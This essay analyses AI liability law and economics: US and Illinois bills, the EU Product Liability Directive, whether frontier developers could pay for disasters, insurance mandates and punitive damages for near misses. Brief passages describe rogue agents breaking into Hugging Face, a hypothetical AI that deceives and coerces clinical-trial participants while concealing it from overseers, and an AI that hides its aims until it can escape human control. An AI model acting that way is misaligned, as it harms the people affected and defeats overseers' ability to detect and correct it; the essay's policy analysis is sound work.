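Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act* in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes while a "learned professional" such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer is using it to serve a client.

To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the model is supposed to behave. It must publish both before release and keep them up to date. The bill would override state liability rules in this area, but it is much narrower than a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was debating at the time, as PYMNTS notes.

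Most people harmed by AI errors covered by the RISE Act would be patients or clients, who could still sue the professional. The professional would therefore have good reason to check the model's work, and it would help if the developer published the model's limits. But a doctor cannot retrain a model. Suppose a $5 million fix would prevent 100 errors that cost patients $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. An immune developer would make the fix only if doctors or their insurers noticed the errors and paid more for a better product. Large hospital groups might do this, but a doctor working alone probably could not, and her malpractice insurance might not cover the largest claims.

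Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would limit AI developers' liability for disasters. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A developer of a frontier model that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publishing condition by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026).

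Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing. The $400 million safety measure would save the hypothetical developer no damages unless a court decided that skipping it was reckless, which would depend on what the developer knew. A company that studied its model closely and found the 2% risk would be more likely to be held liable than one that had avoided investigating. The transparency report would reduce this problem, but a company can report honestly on a system it has tested poorly.

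The Price-Anderson Act also limits what reactor owners pay, but it requires them to carry insurance for harm below the limit. SB 3444 would remove a careless developer's liability from the first dollar without requiring insurance or a fund for victims. Limited liability already excuses a developer from damages it cannot afford, and the bill would extend that protection to damages it could pay.

The bill stalled on 22 May 2026, when the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Both chambers instead passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish reports on risk, disclose serious safety incidents and pay for annual independent audits. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported in June that SB 315 was on its way to the governor. The reports and audits could give victims better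 evidence, but evidence alone does not give them a right to sue.

### Bills that would expose developers to more claims

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Victims could sue over a careless design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that deploys someone else's model would be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the model or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to take away these rights. The Illinois bill *SB3502* contains similar rules at state level, including the one for deployers.

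Legally classifying AI as a product would help a person injured by a chatbot more than it would help Hugging Face. Nobody had sold Hugging Face the agents that broke in, and OpenAI was still testing the models. A court might hold that product liability does not apply to an experiment, so a law against defective products might not cover accidents during development.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on 7 October 2026 that addresses such cases more directly. The CLAIM Act would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue those developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a broader plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

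A week earlier, on 30 September, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the liability would apply to users as well as makers, and that the senators wanted to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability could deter an executive whose company is too poor to pay damages. But it usually requires proof of what a particular person knew, and OpenAI says nobody there knew about the attack while it was happening.

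All these proposals would raise *q*, the victim's chance of winning, but none is mainly meant to raise *y*, what the developer has to lose. For the hypothetical developer, raising *q* from one in four to certainty would increase the value of the safety measure from $50 million to $200 million a year, still only half its cost. The same change would lead a developer with $200 billion to adopt the measure instead of refusing it. Making lawsuits easier to win would therefore do most to change the behaviour of companies that can pay.

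The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and the AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee. Any federal bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Durbin is retiring, so a reintroduced AI LEAD Act would need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate.

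### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that President Trump has rejected new safeguards but wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026 the president's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

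There is a reasonable case for relying on liability. A developer knows more about its models than a regulator does, and if it has to pay for accidents, it can look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Rules can go out of date, whereas a duty to pay for harm also covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Shavell set out this advantage of liability in a 1984 article comparing it with safety regulation. He also wrote that regulation does better when those who cause harm cannot pay for all of it or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and both could be true of the worst AI accidents.

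The administration is also relying on law that may be too weak. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws would let the federal government hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Officials who prefer liability to regulation therefore seem to have a reason to support something like the CLAIM Act. For professional uses of AI, the RISE Act would instead remove some of the liability that the administration wants to rely on.

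### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People don't have to prove carelessness to claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or the loss of personal data files.

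The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard for a victim to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume whichever point the victim has shown to be likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. In the model's terms, Europe has raised *q* for ordinary consumers. Countries can also no longer cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, as the old directive allowed.

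Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. In most countries, a developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might cover some unexpected behaviour by AI models. The directive does not require companies to have insurance, but if a company has gone bankrupt, countries may compensate victims through special funds, preferably without using taxpayers' money.

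In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims, including companies, sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's failure to follow certain safety rules and the harm its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's law.

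### The argument that shields help innovation

Senator Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, argues that legal risk and differing state rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. Inventors also keep only a small part of the value they create, which strengthens the argument. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of it. A company that receives a fraction of a product's benefits but pays for all its harm will abandon some products that do much more good than harm.

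Suppose the invented developer's product earns it $1 billion a year and is worth another $4 billion to its customers. With the safety measure, the product costs society $1.4 billion a year, so the developer should go ahead with it. A developer that had to pay that whole cost would lose $400 million a year and drop the product.

But this developer has only $20 billion to lose, so it launches the product without the measure and makes $600 million a year. A shield would raise its profit to $1 billion without changing its decision. Limited liability already gives a company with few assets much of the encouragement a shield would. A shield would matter more to a very rich developer, but liability can also do the most to make such a developer careful. A government that wanted more of the product could subsidise it, or research on it, without removing the incentive to take precautions.

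The evidence on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) used insurance data to measure how much liability American manufacturers expected. At low and moderate levels, higher expected liability went with more research and more new products. At very high levels, it went with less research and fewer new products. At the average level in the sample, liability raised spending on research relative to sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as would be expected if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits over unsafe designs.

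Nobody has worked out where AI developers are on this curve. With so few successful claims, their expected liability for harm to third parties is probably still low enough that more of it would not be expected to reduce research. However, a single claim for a disaster could be far larger than anything in Viscusi and Moore's data, and comparing manufacturers cannot fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between their industries.

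*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that patents on medical devices fell in American states that limited what doctors and hospitals had to pay for malpractice. They fell most in the fields of medicine where doctors were most likely to face a claim. This is probably because doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, so reducing their liability also reduces the market for it. Lower liability could also encourage innovation by making doctors less afraid to try new devices, but that effect appears to have been smaller. The number of highest-quality patents did not change, so the lost inventions may mostly have been modest ones.

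This finding counts against a general liability shield for AI. A hospital that could be sued for a model's mistakes has reason to buy a more reliable model, or software that checks the model's answers. The RISE Act would preserve that incentive because the hospital and its doctors would remain liable, but a law that also protected users would remove it.

The best evidence for shields is another paper by Galasso and Luo, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). It examines what happened after jaw implants sold by a small company, Vitek, broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and it and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Patents on implants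 fell sharply compared with patents on other medical devices. Suppliers' own patents on such materials did not fall significantly, so the damage to innovation was among their customers, the implant makers.

Vitek was judgment-proof, so its victims sued DuPont, which had money. An AI developer that sells access to its model to thousands of small firms is in a similar position. If the firms cannot pay, their victims will sue the developer, which may then refuse to serve medical start-ups or charge them much more. This would harm innovation at the start-ups, and the harm would not show up in the developer's own research. Requiring the small firms to carry insurance would solve part of the problem, because their victims would have less reason to sue the developer.

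In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability, unless they had made the implant or delivered material that failed to meet the agreed specification. A similar law could shield AI developers when a customer misuses a sound model. It would be harder to write, because a buyer can test whether a batch of polymer meets its specification, but nobody can yet list everything a general-purpose model might do. It would not cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where no customer was at fault.

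## Could the largest AI developers pay for a disaster?

Victims who win in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. In late 2026, several of the largest AI developers could probably pay $20 billion in damages, and a few could pay $100 billion. How much victims would receive depends on how the disaster affected the developer's value and on who else had a claim to its assets. It is also disputed how much a developer's ability to pay affects how careful it is, because developers have reasons to move quickly and to be cautious that have little to do with damages.

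### A sudden $20 billion bill

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked in 2025 which developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed $20 billion. He chose that amount because he thinks no company's insurance policies add up to more. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars. The test therefore shows where insurance could add to what victims receive, but it does not estimate how much damage an AI system could do.

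Trout judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily survive the bill, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought small start-ups would probably go bankrupt. In mid-2025, for example, investors valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion, less than the bill. Start-ups' main assets were algorithms and brands, which may fetch little in a bankruptcy sale, and skilled staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce agreements that forbid it.

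He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither was likely to have $20 billion to spare, but their investors might have put in more money. Investors might also have rushed to sell, which could have forced a bankruptcy.

Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI safer than the other start-ups, partly because it had a supercomputer and the backing of Musk, who was then worth about $374 billion. Musk's backing is a weak reason, because limited liability would protect his other wealth unless he chose to rescue the company.

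### The same test in late 2026

Trout's figures for Anthropic are now badly out of date. He put its revenue at about $2 billion a year and its value at about $60 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented computers at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into its shares became more valuable as the company did.

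Before it went public, Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). On 18 November it priced an offering of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which would raise $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That would give it roughly $200 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would take about a tenth of that.

A $100 billion judgment would take about half, and Anthropic might then struggle to pay for computers. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, or about $45 billion a year on average, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts listed in its first filing.

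Whether Anthropic survived would then depend on its customers. If the disaster halved its sales while its costs stayed at the third-quarter level of $17.5 billion, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter and use up the remaining $100 billion in less than three years. It could cut some costs, but payments on new data centre contracts would also start to fall due. Because lawsuits take years, a developer might already have spent its cash by the time a court ordered it to pay.

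OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal put its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion (cited in Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), while the Financial Times put it at $13.5 billion (cited in Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The two newspapers may have counted different costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

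A $20 billion judgment would cost OpenAI as much as it now spends beyond its income in five months. It could pay if it had enough cash on hand, but it is still a private company, so outsiders rely mostly on leaked figures about its finances. Raising the money would be harder than in 2025. OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and has promised to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). A $100 billion judgment would probably bankrupt it unless someone rescued it.

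xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market debut was the largest ever. SpaceX could probably raise $20 billion, but its rockets and satellites would help victims only if the company that owned them was liable. If a subsidiary trained and ran the models, victims might be able to collect only from the subsidiary.

| Developer | $20 billion, on Trout's 2025 figures | $20 billion, late 2026 | $100 billion, late 2026 |
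|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Could pay | Could pay | Probably could pay |
| Anthropic | Uncertain | Could pay | Could pay, but might fail later |
| OpenAI | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably could not pay |
| xAI (now in SpaceX) | Probably could pay | Probably, if SpaceX itself is liable | Uncertain |
| Small start-ups | Probably could not pay | Probably could not pay | Could not pay |

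Anthropic went from doubtful solvency to being solvent in less than eighteen months. A fall in demand for AI could reverse this just as fast, and a regulator that checked developers' finances once a year might miss it.

### Why a high valuation does not pay victims

Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is 75 times the $20 billion in the test, but Anthropic cannot spend its market value, which is what investors would pay for its shares. Apart from the money it raised by selling new shares, the $1.5 trillion belongs to its shareholders, whom limited liability protects.

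A developer could raise cash after a disaster by selling new shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it could raise $100 billion by giving new investors about 6% of the company. If the disaster had cut its value to $150 billion, raising the same sum would take 40% of the company, and few investors would want to buy if most of their money went straight to victims.

A disaster can quickly destroy most of a company's value, as happened to the California power company PG&E. One of its power lines started a wildfire in November 2018 that killed 85 people. By mid-January its shares had lost more than 80% of their value, and it filed for bankruptcy that month, facing possible claims of $30 billion from this and earlier fires. An AI developer's value could fall further, because it depends more on expected growth. The developer's customers can also switch to another model, whereas PG&E still owned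 power lines that millions of Californians needed.

### Where victims stand in the queue

In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid before accident victims, but only up to the value of the assets that secure their loans. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, and some unpaid wages and taxes are also paid before victims and other unsecured creditors. If the company is liquidated, punitive damages are paid after compensation for victims' losses. Shareholders are paid last.

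A bankrupt company that wants to keep operating usually has to borrow, and the new loans generally rank ahead of older unsecured debts. PG&E arranged $5.5 billion of such loans. Most of its older bonds were unsecured, so in law the bondholders ranked equally with the fire victims. Even so, the bondholders recovered essentially everything they were owed. Insurers that had already paid for burnt homes settled for $11 billion in cash. The victims received a trust nominally worth $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. When the plan took effect in July 2020, the shares were worth about a third less than planned. The trust has since paid victims about 70% of their approved claims.

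Victims therefore did worse than creditors of the same rank, and their compensation depended on the financial recovery of the company that had burnt their homes. Still, 70% is a good result for a mass injury. It was possible because PG&E had a monopoly and could keep charging its customers.

If an AI developer went bankrupt, its suppliers could take a much larger share of the money than PG&E's suppliers did. A bankrupt company can abandon a long contract, but the supplier can then claim for its losses, and that claim ranks equally with the victims' claims. Suppose a developer has $100 billion left, owes victims $100 billion, and abandons computing contracts, leaving suppliers with $300 billion in losses. Each creditor receives 25 cents on the dollar, so victims get $25 billion instead of the full $100 billion they would have received without the suppliers' claims.

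The suppliers' claims would be smaller than the contracts' face value, because a supplier must subtract what it can earn by renting the computers to someone else. It would earn less, and so could claim more, if the disaster had also reduced demand for AI. The law also limits landlords' claims for future rent. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments are so large that even a small fraction of them could be about as large as the victims' claims.

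Tully reports that Anthropic is also starting to buy chips for data centres that other companies run, instead of renting everything. If it bought them with loans secured on the chips, the lenders would be repaid from the sale of the chips before victims received anything. Anthropic's large cash reserves would be more useful to victims, unless it had pledged them to a lender.

Victims outside the United States may also have trouble collecting damages. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a judgment may be hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in the country where people were hurt. Victims might then have to persuade a court in the developer's own country to enforce it.

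### What cover developers can buy

Trout found that developers' ordinary insurance probably covers most of the accidents that have happened so far, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy. Some policies cover mistakes in technology services, and others cover bodily injury and property damage. A few cyber policies might pay if a developer's carelessness made a data breach worse. Few policies mention AI, but courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous.

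Insurers can avoid that risk by excluding AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, has prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout warned that existing cover could shrink rapidly if many insurers adopted such exclusions. In September 2026, CSIS described a retreat by insurers, which suggests that this has begun. CSIS proposed four government interventions to build a larger insurance market, mainly so that businesses would adopt AI faster. A market that achieved this might still leave disasters uncovered.

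Even without an AI exclusion, standard policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout. These are among the worst harms a criminal or rogue agent might use a model to cause. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer would pay only $5 million for a data breach that hurt 100,000 people and led to 50 lawsuits.

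Developers have bought little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the bill in Trout's test, so a developer's ability to pay would depend almost entirely on its own assets.

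EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. This warning fits what insurers have been doing, though companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in such a filing. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion in spare capital in 2023, but that money also backs their policies on houses, cars and factories.

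### Reasons for haste that have nothing to do with bankruptcy

Trout had argued in earlier work that developers might take too little care mainly because they would be unable to pay for a disaster. He expected to reach the same conclusion again but changed his mind. He points out that the judgment-proof model assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident.

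This is an intuition about two people, and it has another explanation. If victims rarely win lawsuits, extra cash in the bank is hardly at risk, so the executives would have no reason to behave differently. Trout's other arguments are better. He thinks the race for market share does more damage, because a precaution that delays a product gives rivals time to take customers.

Money alone would not fix this. Suppose the invented developer can now pay for the whole $100 billion disaster, and that an extra month of testing its models would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. The delay would cost it $2 billion a year in profit, which would go to a rival. Customers would lose only $200 million a year, because the rival's model is nearly as good. The reduction in risk is worth $1 billion a year, so society would gain $800 million a year from the extra testing. The developer would be $1 billion a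 year worse off overall, so it skips the tests, although it expects to pay for all the harm. Larger asset requirements would not change its decision, but a rule that delayed its rivals equally might.

The filing partly supports this. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A company that believes this will see any delay as very harmful to its business.

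Start-ups that spend more than they earn feel the pressure most. Trout argues that investors may stop funding a start-up if it misses its growth targets, and that its managers will worry about this more than about a rare accident. The bankers who gambled when their capital was nearly gone were in a similar position. OpenAI, with its large losses and reduced fundraising target, fits this description better than Google does.

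Trout also cites some direct evidence that developers neglect the worst risks. Companies have reportedly rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or run them after release, and OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question listed biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that researchers think catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey measures opinions, though, not what developers spend.

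### What founders believe and what shareholders could lose

Some founders have said that advanced AI could decide the future of humanity. A founder who believes this, and also believes that a rival would be more reckless, can conclude that going faster is the responsible choice. The prospect of paying damages has little influence on someone who reasons this way. Trout adds that a young industry full of start-ups tends to attract overconfident people.

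Anthropic's structure gives its founders' beliefs more weight than usual. Its seven founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), though their other shares still give them a financial interest. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can choose a majority of the board. The company must also balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit. These arrangements could make Anthropic more careful than a profit-seeking company, or less responsive to liability, depending on what the founders and trustees believe.

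The simple model also ignores future profits, which give a company a reason to be cautious. If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, its shareholders would lose the $1.5 trillion at which the offering valued it. Cutting the yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would therefore be worth $15 billion to them, 15 times the $1 billion that the same reduction is worth to the victims in the invented example. Shareholders' fear of losing the company's value can therefore help protect potential victims, even though victims could not collect that value as compensation.

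That fear encourages caution only if a disaster would ruin the company. Customers might stay if the model was the best available, and the government might protect a developer that the armed forces or hospitals relied on. The valuation also gives the company a reason to hurry. If a month's delay raised the chance of fatally losing the race by one percentage point, it would cost the same shareholders an expected $15 billion, and the two effects would cancel out.

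A disaster could also hurt other developers. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors about a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). After such an incident, regulators might restrict the whole industry, or customers might lose trust in it. A developer that considers only its own shareholders ignores this loss to its rivals, so it still has too little reason to be careful.

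Trout is probably right that, for accidents of around $20 billion, lack of money is not the main problem at the richest developers. Lack of money still matters for small start-ups, and perhaps for OpenAI. His conclusion depends on the size of the accident, which he chose to match what insurers could cover. His earlier and later arguments both lead him to recommend compulsory insurance. His employer would presumably welcome that, although he says the company did not fund the research.

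### Harms that no company could pay for

Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, considers a hypothetical accident that kills a million people. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the damages could exceed $10 trillion. That is over six times what Anthropic was worth at its offering and about nine times the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers.

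Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets could halve a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its system causes $10 trillion of harm. The reduction would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $10 million to the developer if it counted only those assets. If its shareholders stood to lose $1.5 trillion in market value, the reduction would be worth $75 million a year to them. Even the most valuable developers would then have nearly as little incentive to prevent harm as a small driller with a leaking well.

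Nobody could sue over human extinction, and Weil adds that a lesser catastrophe could disrupt society so badly that the courts stopped working. In either case, the expected damages would be zero however much money the developer had.

Trout answers that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of the worst ones, to the extent that the same failures cause both. This is plausible for some precautions, such as better security, which makes a model harder to steal whether the thief wants to rob a hospital or build a weapon. But Weil describes an AI system that hides its aims and behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might cause no smaller accidents beforehand, so a developer that learned only from its insurance claims would have no warning.

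## Proposals to make AI developers bear more of the risk

Raising the damages for a disaster gives a developer no more reason to prevent it if the damages would already exceed everything the developer owns. Several writers have therefore proposed that courts or governments collect money at another time or from someone else. They would charge a developer for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, make it buy insurance, make its rivals pay what it cannot, charge it a fee before it trains a model, or have investors put up money in advance. Others would rely less on payment and let a regulator decide which models a developer may release.

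### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the harm it did, and it could afford to because the catastrophe did not happen.

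Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them and conceals this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If a jury also found that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would divide this sum among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages.

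The same idea could persuade the invented developer to adopt its $400 million safety measure. The measure cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which saves the developer only $200 million a year because it has only $20 billion to lose. Suppose the measure also cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would add $50 million to the saving, and the developer would still refuse. If a court instead awarded $4 billion for that accident, made up of $1 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages, the developer could afford to pay, and the total saving would rise to $400 million, just enough to cover the cost of the measure.

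However, a $4 billion award would not correct the activity level. The developer would launch its product because the $1 billion it brings in each year exceeds the $800 million cost of the measure and the expected damages, even though the total cost to society is $1.45 billion.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive award, *S*:

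*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to collect damages for. *CP* is the victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total expected loss from accidents the company could pay for. *EP* measures how much the uncollectable risk falls when the company takes precautions against this kind of injury, and *EA* is the average of *EP* across all injuries the company could pay for. An injury closely tied to the larger danger therefore brings a larger award. Weil would have juries estimate *N* as a reasonable person would have when the company trained or released the model, with the help of tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies.

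For the invented developer, the uncollectable part of the disaster is $80 billion, so a 2% yearly chance makes *N* $1.6 billion. Because the smaller accident happens only one year in ten, the punitive award would have to be $16 billion, and the developer would pay $17 billion in all. It would then take the whole harm into account, adopt the measure and drop the product. But one such award would leave it with $3 billion and much less reason to be careful afterwards. Weil's clinical trial figures omit the adjustment for how often the smaller accident happens. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

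The legal obstacles are large. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but would prefer legislation, because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to build. He concedes that juries would find it hard to estimate the size of an unrealised risk, but replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier, without knowing how the system failed.

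In his 2024 paper on government insurance, Trout doubts that this would give developers a clear enough signal. He expects juries' estimates to vary widely, so a developer might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. He also warns that smaller accidents linked to the larger danger may be hard to find.

Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger. Suppose a filter costs $100 million a year and cuts the chance of the $1 billion accident from 10% to 1%, but leaves the chance of disaster at 2%. If courts always awarded $4 billion, the filter would save the developer $360 million a year. With the filter in place, the safety measure would save it only $220 million, so it would buy the filter and refuse the safety measure. The chance of disaster would stay at 2%, and most of the smaller accidents that could have warned society of it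 would no longer happen.

Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. When smaller accidents become rarer but the uncollectable risk stays the same, the formula raises the punitive award for each accident to compensate. The filter would raise that award to $160 billion, so installing it would not reduce the expected punitive damages of a developer with unlimited money. But the hypothetical developer can pay only $20 billion, so the filter would cut its expected payments for the smaller accident from $1.7 billion a year to $200 million. The formula works only while the award stays below what the developer can pay.

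This approach therefore depends on how often warnings occur. Weil calculates that punitive damages could account for harms 1,000 times larger than the most a company could pay or insure if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there are ten. If warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider making developers get approval before release, as drug companies must. He would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and would bar the release of any model that neither an insurer nor the developer's investors would back. He was due to present these proposals in a talk in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

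### A narrow insurance requirement with a high limit

In 2025 Trout compared two ways of making AI companies buy liability insurance. He rejected the one that would require many developers and users of AI to have around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. It would let insurers exclude disasters, and let companies buy the policy from a captive, an insurance company they own. He expects several insurers to compete for this business, put little work into studying the risk and learn about it from claims instead. He also expects Google and Microsoft to use their captives, which would have little reason to question their parent companies' plans.

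Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophic risks. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating. The insurer could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents. Captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not count. Trout concentrates on disasters that hurt strangers because customers already punish a company whose products often hurt them. Selling large policies to a few developers would also give an insurer more reason to examine each customer.

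Nobody sells such cover now. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of it at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they don't, it would force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association, where insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. Developers would prefer the mutual because it would return any surplus to them, and it could borrow their engineers to judge the risks.

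Whether a $2 billion policy would change a developer's behaviour depends on both the premium and the discount for taking care. At a premium of 10% of the cover, the hypothetical developer would pay $200 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium for a developer that adopted the safety measure, the $100 million saving would bring the measure's total value to the developer to $300 million a year, still $100 million less than it costs. A $4 billion policy on the same terms would make the measure worth as much as it costs. An insurer that charged only its expected losses would have to provide about $20 billion of cover to achieve this, so expensive insurance rewards care more per dollar of cover, provided that the price falls for careful customers.

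Insurers could also refuse cover to developers that lack certain safeguards, as some cyber insurers did. But the $400 million precaution would save an insurer with $2 billion at stake only $20 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it. It might well insist on a cheap precaution. The proposal therefore looks more useful for spreading known, inexpensive safeguards and paying for shared research than for making developers accept costly delays.

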